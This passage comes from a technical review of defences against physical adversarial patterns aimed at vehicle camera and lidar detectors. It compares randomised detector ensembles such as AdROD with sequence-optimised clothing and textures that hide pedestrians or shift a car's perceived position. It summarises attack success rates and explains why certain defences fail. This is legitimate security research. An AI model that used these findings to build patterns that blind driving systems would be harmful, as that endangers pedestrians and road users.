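| Lowers the energy score directly | 76.1% | 72.4% |
| Suppresses jitter | 78.4% | 72.5% |

The direct attack was the most effective because it sometimes made appearance and movement match the same wrong label. Unlike in the PhySense tests, the attacker could calculate how each change in the pattern affected the defence's output, so 72.4% is probably a more realistic estimate of what remains of the defence under a determined attack. In an example sequence, the adaptive pattern kept the score close to the threshold but could not restore it to a clean object's level.

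All these results come from recorded datasets with simulated patterns, not from road tests. This matters particularly for a method that relies on jitter, because clean objects may jitter more on the road than in the datasets when the camera vibrates on rough surfaces or passing traffic interrupts tracks. Printed patterns may also jitter more than simulated ones, as the unstable boxes in PercepGuard's road test suggest. A road test would have to measure both effects to show whether a threshold of 0.2 still separates attacked objects from clean ones.

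## Outdoor trials and driving simulations of randomised detector ensembles

Motion checks examine a detector's output, so they can do little when a pattern keeps an object out of that output. Randomised ensembles defend against these hiding attacks by randomly generating several new versions of the detector, as often as once per frame, and combining their detections. The attacker then has to hide the object from models that did not exist when the pattern was designed.

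The most extensive tests of randomised detector ensembles for vehicle cameras are in *AdROD*, from August 2026. They include still images, a printed stop sign outdoors, recordings from another organisation's car and a closed-loop driving simulation.

### Why a fixed ensemble is a single target

Ten detectors with a fixed rule for combining their outputs are mathematically equivalent to one larger detector. An attacker with a copy can calculate how each pixel of a pattern affects the combined output and optimise the pattern as they would against a single detector. Fooling ten models together is harder than fooling one, but the ensemble doesn't change while the attacker optimises the pattern.

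He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combined defences for image classifiers. One compared the classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified copies, another used an ensemble of specialised classifiers, and the third combined three separate detectors of adversarial images. Adaptive attacks defeated all three defences with small changes to the image. Getting past the three detectors together took hardly more distortion than getting past the strongest one alone.

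If the software generates a new detector f_z from random noise z for every frame, the attacker no longer knows which detector the pattern will face. The attacker can still look for the pattern p that works best on average:

min over p of E_z[ L_hide( f_z(x′) ) ]

Here x′ is the image with the pattern in it, and L_hide is large while the detector still finds the object. This is expectation over transformation, but averaged over detectors as well as transformations, so an attacker can still optimise a pattern when the detectors are random. An attacker who has the generator can also produce any number of detectors to train the pattern against. A printed pattern is finished long before the car encounters it, so the differences between the car's detectors matter more than how quickly it replaces them.

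### Which side gains from repeated draws

A pattern that stays in view for 30 frames is subject to 30 random draws. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) show in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that this can help the attacker. If a randomised classifier labels an attacked image correctly with probability p, it is right in all of N attempts with probability pᴺ, which is 21% for p = 0.95 and N = 30. A classifier without randomness gives the same answer every time, so repeating the attempt doesn't help the attacker.

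Their attacker needs only one error, whereas an attack that hides a tracked object needs an unbroken run of them. If a pattern fools 80% of the possible detectors and each frame's detector is drawn independently, the pattern hides the object in six consecutive frames 26% of the time (0.8⁶) and in 40 consecutive frames about 0.01% of the time. Random draws can therefore break up the correlated errors that weaken a vote over frames, but only if failures depend on which detector is drawn. A pattern that fools almost every possible detector at 8 metres will hide the object in almost every frame at that distance.

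Lucas and colleagues also doubt that randomised defences work because of their randomness. One defence they studied adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns it did as well as with fresh noise, so most of the protection came from the cleaning step. A convincing test of a randomised ensemble should therefore include a fixed version for comparison.

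### From traffic-sign classifiers to lidar

These defences generate detectors with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, because there is no time to train ten new detectors between two camera frames. Each new noise vector given to the hypernetwork produces a new model. Early experiments used small image classifiers. *Generating Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (2018) reports that ensembles of 100 generated classifiers lowered the success of images designed to fool one of them. In *HyperGAN* (2019), images that fooled one generated network fooled only 50–70% of a larger ensemble.

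*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to traffic signs. Its hypernetwork took 0.1 milliseconds to generate a small sign classifier on an embedded computer, while an earlier method needed 45 minutes to retrain 20 of them. The software accepts the majority label if enough classifiers agree and otherwise passes the image to a human operator.

When the attacker had the exact ensemble in use, 52% of adversarial images got past this check at a false positive rate of 1.1%. With newly generated ensembles and a false positive rate of about 2%, 88.2% of patched images failed to mislead the system. This second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacker designed the patches on a separate model, where they worked on only 33.1% of images, and the calculation assumes that the operator never makes a mistake. The road tests in *Sardino* measured speed and the handling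 of ordinary false detections, but did not include adversarial signs.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) extended the method to lidar in *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection*, with a defence called Hyper3Def. A lidar detector is much larger than a sign classifier, so their hypernetwork generates only some of the detector's layers. The table shows the percentage of frames in which attacks succeeded on KITTI driving data. For the four fixed models, the attacker knew the models exactly. For the generated models, the table shows the most successful of several attacks, including one in which the attacker had the hypernetwork.

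| Attack | No defence | Four fixed models | Four newly generated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards that hide a car | 64.9 | 55.8 | 14.3 |
| Laser points that hide a car | 69.5 | 45.4 | 6.7 |
| Laser points that create a false car | 65.6 | 46.5 | 24.2 |

Lucas and colleagues' work shows the need for this comparison with a fixed version, although the match is imperfect because the researchers trained the fixed models separately instead of generating them. Without an attack, errors varied slightly more among the fixed models than among the generated ones, so a lack of variety is unlikely to explain the fixed models' poor results.

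In a physical trial with boards on tripods, a version of Hyper3Def that activates only when needed restored detection at 8 of the 11 lidar positions where the attack worked. On a third party's vehicle, it restored detection at all 6 positions where the attack worked.

### How AdROD generates a detector

A patch on a stop sign covers part of the sign, whereas the lidar attacks leave most of the target car's shape intact. Varying the weights alone turned out to be too weak a defence for cameras. AdROD therefore also varies the image that each detector receives:

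1. The software draws a vector of random noise.
2. For each layer it changes, two small networks turn the noise into two thin matrices, B and A. The new weights are Θ′ = Θ + BA, where Θ contains the original weights.
3. The same noise determines a shuffling order. The software divides the image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and rearranges the 16 pixels within each block, using a different order for each colour channel.
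4. The new detector processes the shuffled image. Training has always paired each noise vector with its own shuffling order, so the detector can still find ordinary objects.
5. The software repeats this for ten detectors and combines their results.

The matrices make the second step practical because they contain far fewer numbers than Θ. If Θ is a 256 × 256 table of weights, it contains 65,536 numbers, while B (256 × 4) and A (4 × 256) together contain 2,048. For the small YOLO detector in the tests, this reduced the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million. The low-rank change also preserves most of what the original detector has learned.

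Training uses only clean images, so the defence does not depend on examples of known patches. It minimises

L = (1/K) Σₖ L_det,k + (β/N) Σₙ γₙ²

L_det,k is the detection error of detector k, and K is the number of detectors. γₙ measures how strongly the detectors' weights correlate in layer n, averaged over all pairs of detectors, and N is the number of layers. A larger β makes the detectors more varied but less accurate.

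*Parameterized Stochastic Ensemble Defense for Object Detection* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an earlier version that used the same kind of shuffling. That version detected a stop sign with a printed patch in 92% of frames indoors and 98% outdoors.

The ablation in *AdROD* separates the two kinds of variety. It uses the SysAdv stop-sign patch and keeps every object that any of the ten detectors finds.

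| Version | Attack success (% of images) | mAP on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 72.8 | 56.2 |
| Original detector with shuffled images | 83.4 | 13.2 |
| Ten detectors, no added variety | 70.5 | 56.2 |
| Ten detectors, varied weights | 61.3 | 54.4 |
| Ten detectors, shuffling | 49.8 | 47.6 |
| Ten detectors, varied weights and shuffling | 19.5 | 42.4 |

Compared with the ensemble without added variety, varied weights reduce the success rate by 13% and shuffling reduces it by 29%. If the two effects multiplied, using both would leave the rate at about 43%. The actual rate is less than half that, so each kind of variety makes the other more effective.

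Shuffling has little effect on areas of uniform colour, because swapping identical pixels changes nothing. A pattern made of blocks of colour much larger than four pixels should therefore survive shuffling better than fine texture does. Results for a smoothed version of SysAdv fit this expectation. AdROD cut the ordinary version's success rate by 73%, but the smoothed version's by only 59%, to 15.3%. The smoothed version was still the weaker of the two, but the attackers had not optimised it against shuffling.

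### Disagreement as a sign of attack

Keeping every detection from ten detectors also keeps their mistakes, which is why mAP on clean images dropped to 42.4%. A stricter confidence threshold would remove many of these mistakes, but also correct detections of attacked objects, which often have low scores too.

AdROD's always-on mode uses disagreement among its ten detectors to distinguish attacked objects from harmless background. At each candidate position in the image, the software calculates the variance of the detectors' scores for whether an object is there. If six detectors give an attacked sign a score of 0.05 and four give it 0.45, the variance is 0.038. If five detectors give a harmless patch of foliage 0.35 and five give it 0.40, the variance is 0.0006, about 60 times smaller. The sign's scores vary more because the adversarial pattern works on only some of the detectors, whereas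 all ten respond weakly to the foliage.

The software keeps all detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. Below that, it considers only the ten positions in the frame with the most disagreement. It then merges the result with the original detector's boxes, which are usually more accurate. If both sources find the same object and give it the same label, the software keeps the original box.

This raised mAP on clean images to 54.1%, compared with 56.2% for the undefended detector, without weakening the protection against SysAdv. In tests with digitally added patches, attacks on people succeeded in 17.2% of images with rectangular patches and 8.8% with square ones. For the two kinds of patch on cars, the rates were 24.7% and 28.8%. All four rates were above 58% without a defence. The patch-removal methods in the same comparison were much less consistent across objects. AdROD also resisted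 semi-transparent patterns over a whole stop sign up to an opacity of about 30%, beyond which the distortion impaired every detector tested.

### Waiting for a tracked object to vanish

The always-on mode runs all ten generated detectors on every frame. The on-demand mode runs only the original detector until a tracked object disappears suddenly.

A car driving away shrinks before the detector loses it, and an object passing behind a lorry disappears gradually. If an object vanishes without such a change, the software puts it on a watch list and keeps predicting its position with a Kalman filter. The software returns to normal tracking if the detector finds the object again within three frames. Otherwise, it generates detectors one at a time and stops for that frame once it has recovered every object on the list. It accepts only detections that match a predicted position, which keeps most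 of the ensemble's false detections from reaching the planner.

The three-frame wait is a compromise. In the outdoor trial, attacks succeeded in 3.3% of frames with a wait of one frame, 5.8% with three and 7.9% with five, but the one-frame wait triggered the ensemble at almost every brief lapse of the original detector.

A persistent pattern can also outlast this mode. If the ensemble fails to recover a watched object for long enough, the software issues a warning and switches the ensemble off to save computing power. This is sensible after a false alarm, but it also happens when a pattern defeats the ensemble for that long. The vehicle would then need another response to the warning, such as slowing down.

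### A printed sign and a borrowed car

In the outdoor trial, the researchers attached a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign on a private road and approached it with a vehicle-mounted camera. Over the approach from 20 metres, attacks succeeded in an average of 2.5% of frames with the always-on mode and 5.8% with the on-demand mode.

These averages include the first 8 metres of the approach, where the patch had no effect even on the undefended detector. If the vehicle drove at a constant speed and all the failures occurred within 12 metres, the rates there were about 4% and 10%, which is still a large improvement. In one recorded run, the undefended detector stopped detecting the sign at frame 126, and the on-demand mode activated at frame 128, after three consecutive misses.

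The defence also worked with Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. The same outdoor attack succeeded in 63.5% of frames without a defence, about 9% with the always-on mode, and 7.1% with the on-demand mode using up to four generated detectors.

Results were weaker in a vehicle security challenge organised by a third party. A car travelling at 20 km/h recorded ten frames a second with a wide-angle camera, which made the sign look smaller. The researchers prepared one patch for high-resolution images and one for low-resolution images, and received the recordings afterwards. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each attack succeeded.

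| Patch | No defence | Always on | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| High resolution | 75.9 | 31.0 | 34.5 |
| Low resolution | 71.9 | 21.9 | 34.4 |

The paper doesn't give the number of frames, but the smallest counts that match these percentages are 29 for the first patch and 32 for the second, or about three seconds of video each. With 29 frames, the two modes in the first row would differ by one frame. The samples may be too small for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the 2.5% from the researchers' own site does not hold for other cameras.

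The paper also doesn't report whether the remaining misses were scattered or consecutive. Ten misses spread over three seconds would hardly affect a tracker, but ten in a row would last a second and end a track in software that tolerates only six missed frames.

### Stopping at the line in simulation

The researchers used OpenCDA, an automated driving system connected to the CARLA simulator, to examine the effect on driving. The simulated car approached a stop sign with a SysAdv patch at speeds from 20 to 40 km/h. It began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. It then slowed to 5 km/h and tried to halt before the line. When the sign was clean, the car stopped safely at every speed, with or without the defence.

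With the patch present, the undefended car's performance fell rapidly as its speed increased. AdROD's always-on mode missed no stops at speeds up to 40 km/h. Its on-demand mode missed none up to 35 km/h but occasionally missed one at 40 km/h. The sign is in view for fewer frames at that speed, so the tracker has less time to establish a track before the patch takes effect.

In the main test, the researchers adjusted the patch's brightness halfway towards that of its surroundings. A closer match weakened the attack, but at 40 km/h the undefended car still missed more than 50% of stops at a 60% match and more than 10% at a full match. Neither mode of AdROD missed any stops in these additional tests.

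Both modes also stopped the car further from the line than the undefended system did. Between 20 and 35 km/h, the on-demand mode left slightly more room because it could follow the sign continuously once activated, while the always-on mode sometimes reacted later when the detectors did not disagree enough at first. At 40 km/h, the always-on mode left more room because the on-demand mode starts its ensemble only after three missed frames. At 20 frames per second, those frames take 0.15 seconds, during which the car travels 1.7 metres.

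These simulations updated perception 20 times a second, which the always-on mode cannot do on the embedded computer used for the speed tests. The researchers therefore repeated them with slower perception, keeping the car's control system at 20 updates a second. At 20 to 30 km/h, both modes rarely missed a stop or halted beyond the line, even with slow perception, but differences appeared at 40 km/h.

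| | Always on | On demand |
|---|---|---|
| Measured frames per second, no attack | 5.4 | 68.7 |
| Measured frames per second, under attack | 5.4 | 13.9 on average |
| Missed stops at 40 km/h, 20 updates per second | None | Rare |
| Missed stops at 40 km/h, 5–10 updates per second | None | More frequent |

The always-on mode avoided missed stops even at close to its real processing speed. However, the paper describes a lower update rate but does not mention any delay between taking an image and receiving its result. At 5.4 frames per second, processing takes about 0.19 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels about 2 metres. A vehicle with several cameras would also have to share the computer among them.

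The on-demand mode averaged 13.9 frames per second, which is fast enough for a deadline of 100 milliseconds per frame. This speed implies that the software usually needed three or four generated detectors to recover the sign. A stronger pattern that forced it to run all ten would slow it to about the speed of the always-on mode, in the range where the simulated car began to miss more stops.

### How strong were the adaptive attacks?

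In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew everything about the defence except the noise drawn at run time. The attacker optimised a stop-sign patch against the original detector and a practice ensemble, averaging the hiding error over all the detectors. The table shows attack success as a percentage of still images.

| What the attacker had besides the original detector | Practice detectors | Undefended | AdROD, always on |
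|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 72.8 | 19.5 |
| Earlier generated detectors | 2 | 62.5 | 24.1 |
| Earlier generated detectors | 10 | 32.6 | 18.4 |
| The generator | 2 | 62.1 | 25.7 |
| The generator | 10 | 22.2 | 15.3 |
| Both | 2 | 62.8 | 24.5 |
| Both | 10 | 23.4 | 16.9 |

The worst result, 25.7%, is only about 6 percentage points above that of the ordinary attack. Another attack was designed to make the practice detectors agree, so that disagreement between them would no longer make the sign stand out. This made the patch less effective against AdROD at every setting.

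The rows with ten practice detectors cast doubt on the strength of these attacks. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so having it should not make the best possible attack worse. Yet in these rows, the informed attacker did worse than one who knew nothing about the defence. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of hiding a sign from so many different detectors with one patch. That may be true, but the patches also lost most of their effect on the undefended detector, so the optimisation may simply have worked badly. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite trend with ordinary detectors, where optimising against three instead of two made their patch stronger but took much more computation.

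*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) demonstrates, for classifiers, that averaging the error also has a known weakness. In its simple example, an image is two numbers, both equal to 1. One classifier fails if the first number drops below 0, and the other fails if the second does. The attacker may move the image a straight-line distance of 1.2. Reducing only the first number by 1.2 fools one classifier, so the attack succeeds in half of all random draws. Following the average of the two directions reduces each number by only 0.85, which fools neither classifier.

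Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that targets the classifiers one after another and keeps each change only if it does not make the ensemble more accurate. Against this attack, randomised ensembles that had looked stronger than a single adversarially trained classifier were weaker. The ensembles they tested use one randomly chosen model per image, whereas AdROD combines ten detectors, so fooling a few of them is not enough. But they warn that training for variety can make an ensemble look more robust against an averaging attack than it would be against a better one, which is a direct concern for AdROD.

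*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends that attacks average over a defence's randomness, as AdROD's attackers do. The guide also recommends verifying that doubling the number of optimisation steps does not improve the attack, trying attacks that need no gradients, and attacking the defence with its random numbers fixed. *AdROD* reports none of these three checks. The last would be especially informative, because if attackers could beat one known set of ten detectors but not newly drawn ones, the defence's robustness would come from the random draws, as it seems to in Hyper3Def.

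In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the other published defences they examined, including two based on varied ensembles. Developers had already tested almost all of these defences with adaptive attacks, and the new attacks were simpler. The 25.7% is therefore better understood as a lower bound on what an informed attacker can achieve. It also comes from digitally patched photographs. The researchers did not print an adaptive patch or use one in the driving simulation.

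### Objects never detected, and objects that do not exist

The on-demand mode works only if the detector has found an object at least once, so, like ADAV, it misses a parked car that comes into view with a working pattern already on its tailgate. The researchers consider it difficult to keep an object completely hidden in practice, because changes in light and viewing angle usually let the detector find it occasionally. However, a few isolated detections may not be enough to start a track.

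They suggest running the ensemble periodically as a fallback, but do not test this. Based on their timing figures, one full check per second at 20 frames per second would raise average computation from 1.03 to about 1.6 times that of the plain detector, and each checked frame would still take about 0.2 seconds. The always-on mode does not have this gap because it searches every frame without relying on a track.

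Neither mode covers patterns that create false objects, such as a stop sign on a T-shirt or a projected pedestrian. The disagreement rule could make these attacks more effective, because a false stop sign that fools four detectors out of ten produces the same kind of disagreement as a real sign hidden from six, so the software may keep it as a recovered object. Repeated draws also help this attacker, who needs only a few successes to make the car brake.

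Hyper3Def handles false cars better because it discards any object that fewer than half of its models detect. The same rule in AdROD would discard a real stop sign that a pattern had hidden from six of the ten detectors.

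## Patterns optimised over whole sequences as a test of temporal defences

AdROD's on-demand mode and ADAV both depend on the detector finding an object at some point. *AdROD* justifies this by arguing that changes in distance, viewing angle and light make continuous suppression "practically unattainable" outdoors. Sahu and colleagues likewise expect adversarial disturbances to break consistency between successive frames.

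The evidence in *AdROD* comes from stop-sign patches. Two of them, RP₂ and SysAdv, were optimised for their average effect over separate views of the sign at different sizes, which doesn't penalise a patch for letting the detector recover now and then. Even so, the printed SysAdv patch hid the sign completely between 8 and 4 metres. At 40 km/h and 20 frames per second, that stretch lasts about seven frames, long enough to end a track in Apollo. But the detector would have had about 14 frames to start a track before the patch took effect.

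A pattern can keep the on-demand mode from activating just by preventing the few consecutive detections that start a track. Since late 2025, several teams have optimised patterns over video sequences, so that a pattern is penalised each time the detector briefly recovers.

### Clothing that hides a person for a whole clip

In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how often a pattern hides a person for an entire video. They made patterned shirts, trousers and hats, and optimised the pattern over simulated walks, giving the most weight to the frames in which the detector, YOLOv3, was most confident.

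The attack succeeded in a frame if the detector's confidence was below 0.3 or its box hardly overlapped the person. The researchers also counted the videos in which no frame produced a correct detection. The figures for the full version come from 2,160 simulated videos and 200 real clips.

| Version | Successful frames, simulated | Successful frames, real | Videos with no detection, simulated | Videos with no detection, real |
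|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.7% | 86.2% | 73.6% | 39.6% |
| Optimised frame by frame | 86.1% | 71.3% | 43.1% | 4.2% |
| Without the hat | 70.9% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| Without simulated cloth movement | 58.3% | 56.6% | 13.9% | 2.1% |

Optimising over sequences raised the share of frames in real clips in which the pattern hid the person by 15 percentage points, and raised the share of clips with no detection ninefold. If failures were independent across frames, a pattern that works in 86.2% of them would hide a person throughout a 30-frame clip only about 1% of the time. The measured share was 39.6%, so the failures were strongly concentrated in certain clips.

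The share of frames in which a pattern works is also a poor predictor of whether it hides a person for a whole clip. In real clips, the version without the hat worked in fewer frames than the one optimised frame by frame, but it hid the person throughout three times as many clips. Zhou and colleagues think the hat matters because detectors rely heavily on the head to recognise and locate people.

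These results come from surveillance views. The simulated camera was 4 metres from the person and looked down at 40 to 70 degrees, and the pattern was weakest at 40 degrees, the angle closest to a driver's view. The distance also changed much less than it does when a car approaches. In about 60% of the real clips, the detector still found the person at least once, although a single detection doesn't start a track.

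### Walking pedestrians in reconstructed streets

*MotionPatch*, from November 2026, uses views from vehicle cameras. The researchers reconstructed 88 Waymo driving scenes in three dimensions and added animated pedestrians in patterned clothing, who could pass behind other objects. They trained the pattern on 70 of the scenes. The optimisation lowers the detector's confidence in each frame and penalises differences between neighbouring frames, which discourages brief recoveries.

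The attack succeeded an average of 72.88% of the time across three detectors and three driving datasets, compared with 43.64% for the next-best pattern. The attacker knew the detector in each case. Success ranged from 96.7% for YOLOv5 on nuScenes to 34.2% for Faster R-CNN on Argoverse 2, where an older pattern did slightly better. The comparison doesn't include ordinary clothing as a baseline, but one older pattern succeeded only 4.7% of the time against YOLOv5 on nuScenes, so difficult scenes alone can't explain the 96.7%.

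In an ablation on YOLOv5, removing the reward for steady suppression lowered the success rate by 10.43 points, from 84.95% to 74.52%. Removing the pedestrians' movement lowered it by 25.12 points, and removing the reconstructed scenes lowered it by 22.86. Realistic movement therefore mattered more than the reward for steady suppression. The ablation measures average success, not the length of unbroken runs, so it is only indirect evidence that the reward prevents flicker.

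The pattern remained effective during abrupt movement, with success rates between 77% and 89% across walking, running, hopping and leaping sequences. In simulation, the success rate was close to 100% at 25 metres, whereas the printed stop-sign patch in *AdROD* had no effect beyond 12 metres. The clothing pattern covers the torso, arms and legs, so it remains much more visible from a distance than a patch on a sign.

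The researchers then filmed a person walking in the printed clothing. YOLOv5 detected the person in 7.5% of frames by day and 25.4% at night, when the person was close to the camera in very low light. With every other pattern tested, it detected the person in more than 20% of daytime frames.

Whether a detection rate of 7.5% defeats a temporal defence depends on how the detections are spread across frames. In 60 frames, this rate amounts to four or five detections. If they are independent, the chance of three in a row, enough to start a track in Autoware.AI, is about 2%. If they all fall in consecutive frames, for example as the person turns side-on, a track will start. AdROD's on-demand mode could then respond when the detector loses the person again. The main results of *MotionPatch* don't include the lengths of runs of consecutive detections.

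They also don't test any defence. The other experiments measure transfer from YOLOv5 to 15 different detectors. The pattern succeeded 80.9% of the time against the recent YOLO26, but only 36.5% against RT-DETR, which has a different architecture. Against four models that find objects from a text description, it succeeded between 19% and 40% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know the detector is therefore much less likely to achieve long unbroken runs.

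### AdvSerial and the trackers

*AdvSerial*, from July 2026, targets pedestrian detectors in roadside cameras. It optimises its pattern over eight consecutive frames at a time and penalises a new detection more heavily the longer the person had gone undetected. This penalty made less difference than the reward in *MotionPatch*. Adding it to the method's other two components raised the success rate on a small YOLOv5 detector from 86.35% to 89.85%.

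The pattern was also tested on four trackers in simulated traffic. DeepSORT and ByteTrack link a detector's boxes across frames, and QDTrack also compares the learned appearance of many image regions. SiamRPN++ searches each frame for an area that resembles a stored picture of the object, without using the detector.

| Tracker | Tracking failures, ordinary clothing | Tracking failures, patterned clothing | Longest gap, ordinary clothing | Longest gap, patterned clothing |
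|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 7.7% | 56.7% | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | 8.5% | 89.5% | 8 frames | 47 frames |
| QDTrack | 14.6% | 29.2% | 13 frames | 13 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.6% | 6.2% | 6 frames | 8 frames |

Jia and colleagues recommend keeping a lost track for 60 frames, which is shorter than a gap of 74 frames. The gap is also about five times as long as the interval between the two frames ADAV compares. A defence that waits for the detector to recover loses the object during a gap this long.

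The last two rows are more encouraging. A conspicuous pattern may help a tracker that follows appearance, because the pattern becomes part of the tracker's stored image of the object. But SiamRPN++ needs an initial bounding box, which in a car would normally come from the detector. If the pattern hides the person from the detector from the start, the tracker may never get that box.

The pattern hid a walking person less well in real video than in simulation. The real-world test used five indoor and five outdoor videos, with cameras mounted 3 and 5 metres high. YOLOv5 detected the person in 8.7% of frames while standing, 15.8% while running and 35.6% while walking, compared with 100% in ordinary clothing. At 35.6%, three consecutive detections would occur within 60 frames about 85% of the time if frames were independent. A track would then usually start, and the on-demand mode would have a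 track to use.

### A patch detector and a detector with memory

*AdvSerial* tests two systems that it treats as defences. NAPGuard, one of the better patch detectors in the 2025 benchmark, flagged the AdvSerial pattern in only 1 of 525 real images. It flagged T-SEA, an older pattern, in 378 images and AdvReal, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, in 352.

This evidence concerns the pattern's appearance rather than its behaviour over time. The AdvSerial pattern has no visible seams and covers most of the clothing, while NAPGuard looks for patches that it can enclose in a box. NAPGuard also missed almost all images of two older patterns that had no reward for continuity, flagging 5 images for one and none for the other.

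The test on Sparse4D-v3 is more relevant to temporal defences because this detector carries information about objects from one frame to the next. The researchers used nuScenes-mini, which has only 10 scenes of about 20 seconds each. A higher success rate and a lower average precision mean a stronger attack.

| Pattern | Attack success | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| T-SEA | 36.2% | 57.6% |
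| AdvReal | 36.2% | 57.6% |
| AdvTexture | 42.6% | 56.8% |
| NatPatch | 57.8% | 53.3% |
| AdvTshirt | 64.6% | 54.5% |
| AdvSerial | 65.8% | 51.9% |

The first row shows the detector's failures with no pattern present. If those failures also occur in the other rows, AdvSerial hid about 47% of the pedestrians that Sparse4D-v3 would otherwise have found.

The researchers conclude that the detector's memory filtered out T-SEA and AdvReal because their effect varied from frame to frame, but could not filter out a pattern that suppressed detection consistently. AdvTshirt's results cast doubt on this explanation. AdvTshirt is a much older pattern without AdvSerial's continuity reward, yet its success rate was only 1.2 points lower than AdvSerial's, a difference that means little with 10 scenes. Perhaps AdvTshirt and AdvSerial transfer better to the image features that Sparse4D-v3 uses. Separating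 the two explanations would require switching off the detector's memory or testing AdvSerial without its continuity reward.

The result and Cui and colleagues' test of BEVFormer both show that memory inside a detector is not enough to stop a persistent pattern.

*AdvSerial* also suggests that steady suppression avoids defences that check an object's trajectory, such as PercepGuard. But in its limitations section, it lists trajectory checks and comparisons between cameras as untested, and says that strong smoothing over time might still defeat the attack.

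### From hijacked trackers to a car that seems to drift

An attack that exploits time can hide an object, or it can keep the object visible and move its track. Jia and colleagues introduced the second method, tracker hijacking, in 2019. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* describes later attacks of this kind. In 2022, AttrackZone used projected patterns to hijack Siamese trackers, a family that includes SiamRPN++. In 2025, ControlLoc used physical patterns to change the position and shape that a driving system perceives. Both relied on patterns that change during the attack.

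*Still Camouflage*, from May 2026, uses a fixed texture on a car's bodywork. As another vehicle approaches or passes, its viewing angle changes, and so does the part of the texture it sees. The paper optimises the texture so that each new view shifts the detected three-dimensional box a little further towards the other vehicle's path, while the box's size, heading and confidence stay close to their normal values. The detector still finds the car, but the shifting boxes make it appear to be cutting in.

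The researchers tested this on 220 driving situations from nuScenes, using three camera-only detectors. For SUVs and saloon cars in situations not used to design the texture, the box moved by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres in three consecutive frames. The shift grew from each frame to the next in 70.8% of cases. The researchers then passed these boxes through two simulated chains of tracking, prediction and planning, which braked hard in 55.3% and 62.2% of cases.

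The rate reached 66.7% for the best combination of detector, car type and planner. The often-quoted maximum of 87.5% is seven out of a group of eight, and comes from textures tested on the same situations they were designed on. The paper gives no braking rate for cars without the texture. A weakened version that moved the box by only 0.12 metres in the last frame still caused hard braking in 16% and 23% of cases, so a small disturbance may be enough to trigger it in some of these situations.

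The textures largely failed to transfer between detectors. A texture designed for one detector moved another detector's box by at most 0.13 metres in the last frame. All the results come from recorded images with a simulated texture, not from a painted car.

### Why a smooth drift is hard for motion checks

PercepGuard, the motion check by Man and colleagues, has no inconsistency to detect here, because the label "car" is correct and the drift fits it. PhySense, the system by Yu and colleagues, also checks only what the object is, so it could correctly confirm that the object is a car and leave the false position unchanged.

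The other temporal defences face a similar problem. AdROD's on-demand mode stays off because the car never disappears, and a half-metre shift in one box would barely change the output that ADAV compares.

A check on how cars physically move might work better, at least for a parked car. If the three frames are half a second apart, like the annotated frames in nuScenes, the box drifts sideways at about 0.4 metres per second. This movement is physically impossible for a parked car, which can't slide sideways, and the attack barely changes the box's heading. For a car driving at 36 km/h, the same drift requires a heading change of only about 2 degrees, which would be much harder to distinguish from measurement error.

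Lidar should also reveal the car's true position. *Still Camouflage* discusses combining sensors, checking consistency over time and removing patches as possible defences, and names PercepGuard and PhySense, but tests none of them.

### Is suppression intermittent?

The studies that bear on this question differ in the object, the view and the detector.

| Study | Pattern | View | Detector | Result |
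|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdROD* | Printed patch on a stop sign | Approach from 20 metres | YOLOv5 | No effect beyond 12 metres; sign missed in all frames from 8 to 4 metres |
| Zhou and colleagues | Shirt, trousers and hat | Several camera heights, indoors and outdoors | YOLOv3 | No correct detection in 39.6% of real clips |
| *MotionPatch* | Clothing | Real walks by day and night | YOLOv5 | Person detected in 7.5% and 25.4% of frames |
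| *AdvSerial* | Clothing | Cameras 3 and 5 metres high | YOLOv5 | Walking person detected in 35.6% of frames |

Continuous suppression is clearly possible in some conditions, especially when the clothing covers most of a person, the attacker knows the detector, and the distance changes little during the clip. *AdROD*'s claim holds better for a patch that covers part of a sign, has to work from far away to close up, and is used against a detector its designer didn't know. Even AdvSerial, when designed for YOLOv2, had little effect on the small version of the newer YOLOv12, which still found 92.4% of the pedestrians.

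Driving systems built on vision-language models also failed over long runs of consecutive frames, even though the patches were not specifically optimised for continuity. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* reports runs of at least five frames in 80% of trials for Dolphins, and longer runs in every trial for LeapVAD. OmniDrive, whose image-processing layer treats each frame separately, had shorter runs than LeapVAD. The study suggests that a system that carries context forward may also carry errors forward, although the difference was only about one frame.

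### Pairings that remain untested

None of the three clothing studies tested its pattern against AdROD, ADAV or VOGUES. AdROD's always-on mode is the more promising of its two modes here because it doesn't depend on flicker, but AdROD's published results for people come from small patches in separate photographs. VOGUES looks for the head and limbs, which a patterned hat, shirt and trousers might also disguise.

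Testing PercepGuard and PhySense on the drifting car would show whether they fail to raise an alarm, as their design suggests. A comparison with lidar would be more informative, because the three detectors in the study had no other source for the car's position.

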